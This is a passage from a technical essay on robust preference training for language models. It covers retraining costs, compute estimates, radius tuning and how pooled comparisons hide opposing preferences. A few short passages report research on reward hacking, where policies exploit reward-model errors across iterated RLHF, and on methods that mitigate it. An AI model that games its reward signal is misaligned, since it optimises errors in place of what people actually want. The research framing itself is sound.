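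The worst-group loss limits the expected loss only for populations whose data are a mixture of the groups in training. The training prompts ask about Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, so the bound does not apply to a prompt that asks for the opinion of people in Brazil. The policy may still answer well by generalizing from the countries it has seen, but the worst-group objective does not ensure that. Users who prefer not to disclose a nationality are in a similar position, because every training prompt names one.

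A developer could respond by defining narrower groups, but each would have less data. Dividing the five-country dataset further by two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education would create 120 groups with an average of 21 questions each. If losses within a group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 21 questions has a standard error of 0.13. The group with the highest average loss would often just have an unlucky sample, and training would concentrate on that group. Merging groups makes the estimates more reliable, but it also hides high losses among the people the narrower groups were meant to protect.

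## What a retraining cycle costs

A developer who merges two groups of annotators, splits one, changes the radius, or augments the dataset has to retrain the policy before the change has any effect. In KLDPO, for example, the setting $\tau$ determines how much each preference pair counts during training. Xu and colleagues list it as an input to the algorithm, along with the dataset and the learning rate, but the output is an ordinary set of weights that doesn't include $\tau$. A developer therefore can't adjust the robustness for individual users after training, and would have to train and store two models to offer two levels of it.

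A policy that takes a preference vector in its prompt is less rigid, because training fixes only the list of attributes and the range of directions the policy handles well.

Robust training also adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model, so all of the extra cost comes from training and the work around it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) compares several DRO methods that train the same time-series forecasting model, and each finished version takes 0.1 seconds to process 8,760 test samples. A policy trained with KLDPO likewise writes text as fast as one trained with DPO.

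### The parts of a cycle

In a retraining cycle, the developer first collects new preference pairs, generates them, or relabels old ones. With RLHF, the developer then trains a new reward model. DPO skips that step unless a reward model supplies the labels. Next, the developer trains the policy, usually several times with different settings, and evaluates the results to choose among them. The evaluation has to cover the new preferences and whatever the previous model did well.

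The developer then runs safety checks, because preference training can change both the length of a model's answers and how it responds to harmful requests. After release, companies that have built products on the old model need to test the new one, and the developer may have to run both for a while.

Robust training changes only part of the cost of a retraining cycle. Safety checks and release cost about the same for KLDPO as for DPO, and so does data collection if both use the same pairs. For someone who would run a cycle anyway, the relevant cost is therefore only the difference between the two methods. Mao and colleagues compare retraining with no training, so their objection concerns the cost of the whole cycle.

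### One small run

The following estimate is arithmetic, not a measurement. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, and that a prompt and one response together take 600 tokens. Each pair has two responses, so one pass through the data covers 72 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. The frozen reference model needs no gradients and takes two. The total is

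$$72\times10^{6}\;\times\;8\times10^{9}\;\times\;8\;\approx\;4.6\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At 40% of that speed, the run takes 3.2 hours. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the run costs $8.

Full training wouldn't fit on one 80 GB H100 without memory-saving techniques. With a standard optimizer, it needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 GB, and the reference model adds another 16 GB. A developer would more likely spread the run over eight GPUs and finish in about 25 minutes, using roughly the same number of GPU-hours.

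At this scale, computing is a tiny part of the cost. At the 50 cents per label assumed earlier, one human label per pair would cost $30,000, almost 4,000 times as much as the run. So the claim of "costly retraining" is wrong if it refers to the computation in one small DPO run.

### What robust losses add

Changing the loss formula does not necessarily slow training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) timed DPO and three variants on a model with half a billion parameters, using four consumer GPUs, and found nearly identical training times. The methods combine the same probabilities in different ways, and computing those probabilities takes almost all the time.

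KLDPO and DPO-PRO should add little compute for the same reason. KLDPO needs an extra step when training runs on multiple GPUs. Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs on eight GPUs, so each GPU held at most 16 pairs at once, too few to estimate the average loss reliably. They therefore collected the losses from all the GPUs before computing the weights. This moves very little data because each pair contributes only one number.

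*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* calls the computation that DPO-PRO adds "negligible", which is plausible for a formula with one square root. But the robust loss saves time only because much of the work has moved into preparing the data. The method needs an estimate of how strongly people prefer one response over the other, and producing it can take a lot of computation. For the public health task, the researchers had to solve a planning problem for each of about 3,800 candidate formulas. A language model then judged each of 9,500 pairs ten times, making 95,000 judgments in all.

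Penalties that require extra passes through the model add more training time. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) adds a penalty to DPO to keep recommendations accurate when the data shift. On a dataset of book ratings, one pass through the data took 2,971 seconds with the penalty and 2,482 without it, an increase of 20%. Adding the penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, raised the time from 1,445 to 2,280 seconds, or 58%. The penalty added more seconds to SimPO than to DPO (835 compared with 489), but much of the difference between the percentages comes from SimPO's shorter training time without the penalty, so the percentages alone can mislead.

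Jian and Yang timed TPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, training on UltraFeedback with two H100s. Group weights alone added about 3.5 minutes to DPO's training time. Group weights and prompt movements added 13.8 minutes, and the full method added 14.9.

The prompt movements account for most of this. To find the direction that raises the loss, the algorithm runs a forward and backward pass through both the policy and the reference model before each ordinary training step. By the same count as before, this takes another eight operations per parameter and token, which doubles the total. Under the earlier assumptions, plain DPO would train this model in about 15 minutes on two H100s, so the measured time is close to double. Small models often use GPUs less efficiently than those assumptions imply. If this one did, plain DPO would take longer and the relative overhead would be smaller.

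TPO also rules out the common practice of computing the reference model's probabilities in advance, because it evaluates that model on the moved prompts, which change at every step. In plain DPO, the probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them in every later run, which saves a quarter of the operations.

The 3.5 minutes for group weights is surprisingly long for updating about six numbers, possibly because Jian and Yang use a general-purpose optimization package to keep the weights within their radius. With batches of 64, one pass through 60,000 prompts takes about 940 steps, so the overhead is 0.22 seconds per step. If the package is the cause, this overhead would hardly grow with model size.

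There is less information about the cost of WDPO. Xu and colleagues name its two gradient computations as a limitation and give the hardware they used, but their experimental appendix has no running times. They also had to change the method to train on several GPUs. The theory calls for the square root of an average over many pairs, which is again unreliable when each GPU holds only a few. They dropped the square root, so that each pair has its own penalty. They argue that the new penalty is at least as strong as the old one because a number above 1 is larger than its square root. But the new penalty is weaker when the average is below 1. If the average squared gradient were 0.04, the new penalty would be a fifth of the original, and the same $\rho_o$ would give much less protection.

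The forecasting comparison supports the ranking these calculations suggest. The KL method used the least time and memory of the DRO methods because it has an exact formula for the worst case, while the methods that search a Wasserstein uncertainty set took the longest. That search takes more computation than the penalty used in WDPO, so the result is weak evidence about WDPO's overhead.

The largest measured increase in training time comes from outside language modelling. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst reward function that is still correlated with the one available. In a simulation of glucose control, total training time rose about fivefold, from about 7 hours to 37, an overhead the paper calls "modest". Most of the added time went into training a second network that estimates how far the policy has moved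 from its reference. The paper's RLHF experiment didn't need that network, and the robust method took no more time or memory there than the method it extends.

### Tuning the radius

A developer rarely knows in advance which radius to use, and a poor choice can make a robust method worse than DPO. In the public health task, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* kept DPO-PRO's radius at 0.1. With the original labels, an AI judge preferred DPO-PRO's results to those in the training data 35.3% of the time, compared with 55.0% for DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, the figures were 63.9% for DPO-PRO and 45.0% for DPO.

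TPO has more settings to choose. Jian and Yang searched over two values for the penalty on prompt movements, four step sizes for the group weights, four group radii, four prompt radii and five label radii. Trying every combination would take

$$2\times4\times4\times4\times5 = 640$$

runs. For the 8B model in the estimate above, with TPO doubling the cost of each run, this comes to about 4,100 H100-hours, or $10,000. Repeating each setting with three random seeds would triple that.

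A developer could do far fewer runs by starting from one setting and changing one value at a time, which takes 15 runs, or about 100 hours. This can miss combinations that work well together, but Jian and Yang's tests suggest that some of the search is unnecessary, because accuracy barely depended on the group radius. It depended more on the label radius, which improved accuracy at moderate values and reduced it at large ones.

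More computation cannot settle which validation data to use. Jian and Yang used average accuracy on unshifted data, which measures how well a model predicts the existing annotators, so the radius that scores best won't necessarily be the one that best protects other people. Choosing a radius for users with different tastes requires labels from such users, or at least a good guess about how they differ. A developer who has those labels must also decide whether to keep them all for validation or train on some of them, which might help more than any choice of radius.

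### What multiplies the estimate

The table extends the estimate for a single run. All the figures are calculated from the same 60,000 prompts, GPU speed and response length, and are for an 8B model unless the row gives another size.

| What the developer runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| DPO, one pass through the data | 3.2 |
| TPO, one pass through the data | 6.5 |
| DPO, eight passes | 26 |
| DPO with a 70B model, one pass | 28 |
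| One round of online training, eight responses per prompt | 27 |
| Five reward models, each trained four times | 49 |
| TPO, 15 settings | 97 |
| TPO, 640 settings | 4,100 |

The row with eight passes follows the training schedule Xu and colleagues list for their Llama models, although their leaderboard comparison uses models after two passes. Extra passes are easy to overlook because papers often report a method's cost per pass.

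The reward-model row applies to MaxMin-RLHF. With five inferred groups and four revisions of their membership, the developer trains 20 reward models before training any policy. Starting each model from its previous version would shorten the training considerably.

Online training costs more than DPO on a fixed dataset because the policy has to generate new responses. In the example, it generates eight 500-token responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains on all of them. Generation takes fewer operations per token than training, but it is slowed by the time the GPU spends reading the model's weights from memory. The estimate therefore assumes that generation reaches only 10% of the GPU's maximum speed. It comes to 11 hours for generation, 3 for scoring and 13 for training.

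Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *OR Else* (2026) timed several reinforcement-learning methods on hardware with little memory. Methods that compare responses to the same prompt could generate only two responses at a time, and the software had to repeatedly move the reward model between the main processor and the GPU, which slowed the runs. By a rough extrapolation, four responses would need about 13 GB and eight would need 18–20 GB, more than the hardware had. A developer without large GPUs may therefore be unable to run an online method even if they can afford the GPU-hours.

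Even so, most rows in the table would cost less than $250. Only an exhaustive search, a much larger model, or many rounds of online training would bring the cost of computing close to that of the human labels.

### What developers have published

Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, took 60 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the preference stage added less than 2%. It still took about $5.2\times10^{21}$ operations, over 1,100 times the estimate for one small run. The larger model accounts for a factor of 22, and the rest comes from the amount of data and the computation that reinforcement learning requires.

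The Chinese company DeepSeek published GPU-hours for two newer models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 for all post-training, the stages after the model has learned from general text, out of a total of 2.79 million. At the report's assumed price of $2 an hour, post-training cost $10,000. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for further training of the same base model, mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. That training was for reasoning rather than preferences, but it shows how quickly costs rise when a large model must generate long responses.

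The figures for DeepSeek-V3 exclude earlier research and trial runs. This omission matters for methods as sensitive to their settings as KLDPO and TPO, because finding settings that work can take many trial runs. The Allen Institute for AI goes further by releasing the data and training code for its open Tülu and OLMo models. Outsiders can therefore repeat a final run and measure its cost, but they cannot determine the cost of abandoned runs.

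OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally publish safety evaluations with their main releases, but not GPU-hours for preference training, spending on annotators, or the number of runs they discarded. As a result, nobody outside these companies can say what one of their cycles costs, or how much a robust loss would add. The available evidence does support the narrower claim that the final training run is cheap compared with building the original model. The costs of labelling, evaluation and staff time probably matter more, but developers disclose them least.

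### Why developers repeat the cycle

Even an inexpensive retraining cycle can be a burden if developers must repeat it often. One reason to repeat it is that people's preferences change. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* points out that the same annotator can give different judgments at different times even without any lasting change in taste. This makes real changes in preference harder to detect.

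A developer could test for a lasting change by asking new annotators to label a fixed set of pairs every few months. If the policy agreed with 73% of the labels at first, the developer would need about 1,300 independent labels each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 68%. At 50 cents each, those labels would cost $650, far less than a new dataset. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many labels. A change confined to 5% of users could lower the overall figure by at most five points, so the developer would have to sample that group separately.

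Reward models also become less reliable as the policy changes. Suppose ten responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's score for each contains a random error. The highest-scoring response will on average have an error of 1.5 standard deviations in its favour, or 2.5 if there are 100 responses. Training on these high-scoring responses teaches the policy to produce whatever caused the errors, and its new responses look less and less like the text the reward model was trained on. New comparisons of the policy's latest responses can correct this, but they require another round.

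Published accounts of large projects describe many such rounds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports updating reward models and policies about once a week. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of its RLHF model, with annotators comparing responses from the latest version to keep the reward model accurate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. These models are now old, but the reason for the rounds still applies to any policy trained against a learned reward.

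Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation. Policies exploited the reward model's errors less in later rounds, as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the last. They also compared ways to start each round. Restarting from the base policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model. A developer who wants the reliable option therefore gives up some of the saving from building on the previous policy.

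No new user made any of these rounds necessary. Robust training is supposed to prepare a policy for people outside the data, so the policy should need no further training for a user whose preferences fall inside the uncertainty set. If it works, developers could retrain less often. That could justify doubling the computation in every run, because each cycle avoided also saves a round of labelling and safety checks. The experiments with KLDPO, WDPO and TPO tested fixed shifts after a single period of training, so they don't show how long a robust policy would remain satisfactory as preferences changed.

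### Damage to earlier behaviour

Each new round of training can make a model worse at something it did well before. The Llama 2 researchers noticed that their third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. They had been choosing training examples only from the previous version's responses, so they began including good responses from all earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues found losses on several standard language tests after RLHF and reduced them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training.

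Results from Xu and colleagues and from Jian and Yang show how much such damage can depend on the settings. Both groups trained the same three Llama models with plain DPO, using each model's own responses and labels from the ArmoRM reward model. The table gives the models' percentage scores on difficult mathematics problems and on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

| Model | Mathematics: Xu and colleagues | Mathematics: Jian and Yang | IFEval: Xu and colleagues | IFEval: Jian and Yang |
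|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 | 8.1 | 48 | 51.3 |
| 3B | 8 | 21.4 | 55 | 61.5 |
| 8B | 3 | 19.5 | 62 | 75.4 |

The smallest model scored about the same in mathematics in both sets of experiments, but the 8B model scored more than six times as high in Jian and Yang's experiments as in the earlier ones. This makes it much more likely that DPO damaged the 8B model in the earlier experiments, and that KLDPO's higher mathematics score there (24%) came largely from avoiding that damage.

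The two groups used different prompts, learning rates and numbers of passes, so the cause isn't certain. One likely cause is $\beta$, which was 0.01 for Xu and colleagues and 0.1 for Jian and Yang. To reach a margin of 2, the policy's log-odds must change by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but by 200 when it is 0.01, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from its reference model.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, longer training did more harm. The 8B model's IFEval score fell from 62% after the second pass to 53% after the fourth. A developer who measured only how well the policy predicted preference labels would have missed this drop. Each retraining cycle therefore needs broad tests, even when the new data concern something as narrow as answer length.

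Testing also has to include the users whom earlier cycles helped. Suppose one cycle improves answers for people who want brevity, and the next adds preference pairs from people who want more detail. The second cycle can undo the first cycle's improvement without changing the score on any general benchmark. To avoid this, the developer has to keep test pairs from each group permanently, so the test set grows with every group the developer tries to protect.

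### Adapters and warm starts

Developers can make each cycle cheaper by training fewer parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

Training only an adapter still has to pass gradients back through the frozen layers, but it doesn't compute gradients for their weights, which removes about two of the eight operations in the DPO estimate. The run for the 8B model would take 2.4 hours instead of 3.2. Memory falls much more, because the frozen weights take 16 GB and can also serve as the reference model with the adapter switched off, so the run might fit on one GPU.

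Adapters also make it practical for a developer to store a version for each of several radii and choose among them later, because an adapter with 10 million parameters takes up about 20 MB, compared with 16 GB for a full copy of the model. The developer would still have to train and check each adapter.

Another option is a warm start, in which training continues from the previous policy. If 6,000 of the 60,000 pairs are new, one pass over just the new pairs would take about 20 minutes on an H100. Training only on new pairs increases the risk of losing earlier behaviour, so the developer would normally include some old pairs.

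With a warm start, the choice of reference model has a large effect. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If every cycle takes the previous policy as its new reference, these factors accumulate, and after $k$ cycles with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_k$ the solution is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\cdots+r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

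Five cycles with the same reward at $\beta=0.1$ would therefore give the same policy as one cycle with a fifth of the penalty, $\beta=0.02$. Old preferences also stay in the sum. Suppose the first reward model scored the long vaccine answer one point above the short one, then tastes changed and the second scored it one point below. The two differences cancel, so the policy returns to the original reference model's odds when it should now favour the short answer.

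Keeping the original reference model avoids both problems. The exact solution then depends only on the latest reward, not on where training starts, so the warm start saves time without changing the goal. In practice, training stops before it reaches that solution, so some influence of the old policy would remain.

### A robust policy from an existing one

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, argue that a developer who already has a DPO policy can make it robust without retraining. Their uncertainty set contains reward functions instead of data distributions. Each response $y$ has an estimated reward and a radius $\kappa(x,y)$, which is larger when the data say less about that response. The worst case simply subtracts the radius from the reward. Putting the reduced reward into the exact RLHF solution gives

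$$\pi_{\mathrm{robust}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the robust policy is the DPO policy with uncertain responses made less likely. Changing the radius changes only the last factor. If this worked for language models, the choice of robustness would no longer be fixed in the weights.

The radius comes from a graph that links responses people have compared directly. Suppose annotators have compared response A with B ten times and B with C once. Under Ahmed and colleagues' formula, the radii of A, B and C are then proportional to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.67. If the radii equal these values and $\beta=0.1$, C's odds against A fall by a factor of about 17, whatever its estimated reward.

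Ordinary preference data have too few comparisons for this. Most prompts have just two responses, compared once, so both get the same radius. Their factors are then equal and cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem also requires a chain of comparisons connecting every response to the others, but a language model can write an enormous number of responses that nobody has compared with anything.

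The method could even widen the preference coverage gap, because it suppresses responses that appear in few comparisons, and responses that suit unusual users are likely to be among them. If annotators seldom saw three-sentence answers, the robust policy would write fewer of them. This protects users from responses of unknown quality, but it doesn't help users who would have liked them.

In a small simulated world with risky and safe actions, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. Ahmed and colleagues used a different rule in the language-model test. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and an adapter, calculated an ambiguity score from the policy's own margins, and made outputs with a high score less likely. They made this adjustment at inference time, without changing any weights, although the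 abstract describes the approach as fine-tuning.

Accuracy on the HH dataset was 58% before and after the change. The confidence interval ran from 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and its width suggests a test of about 100 pairs. The average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting. In the simulation, robust training had reduced the policy's margins, as expected from a cautious method, so the larger gap is hard to interpret as a sign that the language model became more robust.

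## Why one policy cannot satisfy opposed preferences

Robust training can change which errors a policy corrects first, but it cannot tailor answers to two people who send the same prompt if the policy has no information that distinguishes them. Suppose 70% of users want answer A and 30% want answer B, and each user values the answer they want at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that always gives A has an average value of 0.7, but its value to the smaller group is 0. Choosing A or B with equal probability raises that group's expected value to 0.5 but lowers the average to 0.5. A policy that receives the user's group as input can give every user the answer they want, for a value of 1 each.

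A policy that gives A with probability $p$ is worth $p$ to the larger group and $1-p$ to the smaller one, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. More data or a better loss function can help a developer find the value of $p$ they want, but no value of $p$ gives an average above 0.7.

### What a compromise answer changes

If a third answer, C, is worth 0.6 to everyone, training for the highest average still produces A. Training for the worst-served group produces C, which raises that group's value from 0 to 0.6 and is better for both groups than the coin toss. Compared with A, the larger group's value drops from 1 to 0.6, and the overall average falls by 0.1.

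Worst-case training selects the compromise, C, whenever its value is above 0.5. Below that, the coin toss would serve the worst-off group better. If C's value were above 0.7, training for the average would select it too.

A compromise can also look like a failure when judged by average value. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. Yet under Bradley-Terry the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, so DPO favours it. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion", but a max-min objective would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that every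 user values above 0.

Max-min objectives have another problem, described earlier for MaxMin-RLHF. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change the result without changing anyone's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the observed choices.

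*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) avoids the problem of added constants by using regret, the amount a group loses compared with the policy that would suit it best. In the vaccine example used for MaxMin-RLHF, the medium answer leaves the majority with a regret of 0.4 and the minority with 0.3. Adding 1 to all the minority's rewards changes neither number, so the medium answer still has the smallest maximum regret.

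Training a policy to reduce the largest regret of any group brought that regret to 1.73 on survey answers from four countries, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO. On simulated personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for DPO. The regret calculations used policies trained for groups that an algorithm had inferred, so the figures are only as reliable as those groups.

### What an uncertainty set can include

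Worst-case training can protect a group only if the uncertainty set contains that group's preferences. The KL divergence that Xu and colleagues use is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}$$

If a labelled pair $z$ has zero probability under the training distribution $P_0$ but positive probability under $P$, the divergence is infinite, so the set excludes $P$ at every finite radius.

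Suppose people who want B make up 30% of users but only 3% of annotators. A radius of 0.46 is enough to include the users' distribution. The radius must be 1.46 if one annotator in a thousand wants B, and 3.53 if one in a million does. If no annotator wants B, no radius is large enough. KLDPO can therefore greatly amplify a rare preference, but only if some annotators hold it. With 60,000 pairs, a radius of 11 allows all the weight to fall on any single pair, so a larger radius has no further effect.

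The theory behind KLDPO assumes that labels follow a Bradley-Terry model, which gives both possible labels for every pair some probability, so the distribution behind the data excludes neither preference. But KLDPO trains on a finite dataset in which most pairs have one label, and the reverse label has zero probability there. A user who wants a short vaccine answer might still benefit if labels on other prompts in the dataset favour short answers, but only because the policy generalizes from them.

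The label-flip set from Jian and Yang can include a preference that no annotator expressed. Its penalty, described earlier, adds $\rho M$ to the loss when the policy's margin $M$ in favour of the labelled answer is positive, where $\rho$ is the share of the opinion on each pair that the worst case may reverse. The loss and its derivative are then

$$L(M)=-\log\sigma(M)+\rho M,\qquad L'(M)=\rho-\frac{1}{1+e^{M}}$$

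Setting the derivative to zero gives the best margin:

$$M^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

If $M$ is negative, reversing labels would only lower the loss, so no labels are reversed in the worst case. The loss then falls as $M$ rises towards zero, so the best margin is never negative. The best margin reaches zero at $\rho=0.5$ and stays there for any larger radius.

The table shows what this means for a policy that started from even odds and fits the loss exactly, with a DPO penalty of $\beta=0.1$.

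| Radius $\rho$ | Best margin | Odds in favour of the labelled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1 million to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

At a radius of $\rho=0.2$, the policy trains as if a fifth of people disagreed with each label, but it would still almost never give those people the answer they want. It would do so more often only at a radius close to 0.5, where it learns almost nothing from the labels. Jian and Yang used radii of at most 0.05 in their general benchmark tests.

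The best margin reaches zero at a smaller $\rho$ when the labels for a prompt are more evenly split. If 70% of the labels favour A and 30% favour B, the best margin is zero from $\rho=0.29$ upwards. With a zero margin, the policy keeps the reference model's odds, so if the reference model favoured A by ten to one, the trained policy would too.

### When pooled comparisons hide the disagreement

Groups that nobody has identified are harder to protect. Chidambaram and colleagues analysed what one can learn about such groups from anonymous comparisons. They assumed that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, where the weights form that person's preference vector, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assumed an unlimited number of people, each making one comparison.

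If half the population has preference vector $v$ and the other half has the opposite vector, $-v$, the population splits 50–50 on every pair of responses. A population with no preferences would produce the same data, so more comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish the two populations.

The same cancellation affects the 70–30 example. With a reward difference of 1, people choose the answer they want 73% of the time, so A wins 59% of all comparisons. A would also win 59% if 40% of people wanted it and the other 60% didn't care. Always giving A fails the 30% who want B in the first population but hurts nobody in the second. A developer who sees only anonymous comparisons of A and B cannot tell whether always giving A would hurt a minority.

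*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split labels reflect lasting differences between people, forced choices by annotators with no clear preference, or both. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would help separate these cases if they used the option honestly.

Recording which labels came from the same person also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reliably show which response has the highest average reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proves that RLHF cannot recover the average reward for every population, even from unlimited data. But two labels from each person are enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and the first paper uses that estimate to correct the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a response between the two with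 the highest average reward, while the corrected version favoured those two.

A second label from each person helps distinguish the 70–30 population from the one where 60% don't care. If everyone compared A and B twice, with independent errors, 39.6% of the first population would choose A both times, compared with 36.4% of the second. A developer would need about 1,800 annotators for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, the second comparison should use a different pair that tests the same taste, since people may remember their first answer.

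Another remedy is to ask people to choose among three responses. Suppose half of them value the long, medium and short vaccine answers at 1, 0 and −1, and the other half value them at −1, 0 and 1. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone valued the three answers equally. But when people choose among all three, they pick the medium answer 24% of the time under the natural extension of Bradley-Terry, compared with 33% if they valued the answers equally.

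Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that, under certain conditions, one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of preference vectors. Extreme preferences must be rare enough, the responses must vary along every relevant feature, and what people see must not depend on their preferences. Many pairwise comparisons from each person can reveal that person's vector, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A reward model with 19 attributes, like ArmoRM, would need at least 19 suitably varied comparisons per person, and more to average out errors.

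They tested the idea on three simulated personalities, each defined by weights on five traits. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each simulated user made one choice. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly for each personality. Where training produced several models, each personality's score comes from the one that suited it best.

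| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model on pooled pairs | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Inferred types, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Inferred types, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The pooled model did little better than guessing for the two opposed personalities. Training on choices among three options raised their accuracy to 58.4%, but this was still far below the accuracy achieved when the types were known. It also slightly lowered accuracy for the third personality. The theorem shows that unlimited data would contain the necessary information, but not that an algorithm will extract it from a realistic amount.

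Pooling did much less harm on the survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The pooled model's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of the models trained on known countries, and slightly higher for Mexico. Each rejected answer was a random alternative, so many pairs probably paired a popular answer with one that few people chose in any country. Average accuracy over such pairs is a poor measure of accuracy on the questions where the countries disagree.

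### How far pooled training can fall short

A developer who must give everyone the same policy would still want the one with the highest average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far below that value a training method can fall. A method's distortion is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the achievable value.

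They assume that every user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the user's value and a larger $b$ means more consistent choices. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and lets the policy represent any mix of responses. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

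$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

even with unlimited data. RLHF cannot exceed the square of this number if nothing keeps the policy near its reference model. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| $b$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
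| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower bound arises because comparisons give too little weight to strong preferences. Suppose $b=5$, about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, and everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Across all users, every comparison splits evenly, so a training method cannot identify the special response. Always giving that response would yield an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response. A policy tailored to each user would average 0.28.

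The gaps between those three numbers are two kinds of loss. The gap between 0.08 and 0.20 arises because the comparisons used in pooled training don't record how much people care. The gap between 0.20 and 0.28 remains even if the developer knows everyone's values, because one policy must serve everybody. In the 70–30 example without a compromise, pooled training already finds the best single answer, so the whole loss is of the second kind.

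Keeping the policy near a reference model can make RLHF's distortion much worse. Suppose again that $b=5$, and that 97% of users value a popular response at 1, a tolerable one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0. The other 3% value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. Against the popular response, the niche one wins 3.6% of comparisons and the tolerable one 3.2%, so if almost all training comparisons involve the popular response, the reward model scores the niche response above the tolerable one.

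If the reference model almost never writes the popular response, the policy effectively has to choose between the other two. RLHF then favours the niche response over the tolerable one, although the niche response has an average value of 0.03 and the tolerable one 0.19, and pooling hurts the majority. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $b$.

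Nash Learning from Human Feedback avoids this failure. It compares policies directly and looks for one that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy equally close to the reference model. Its distortion never exceeds the lower bound in the table, with or without a reference model. Some of RLHF's loss therefore comes from fitting a single reward to everyone, and a different method can avoid that loss using the same comparisons.

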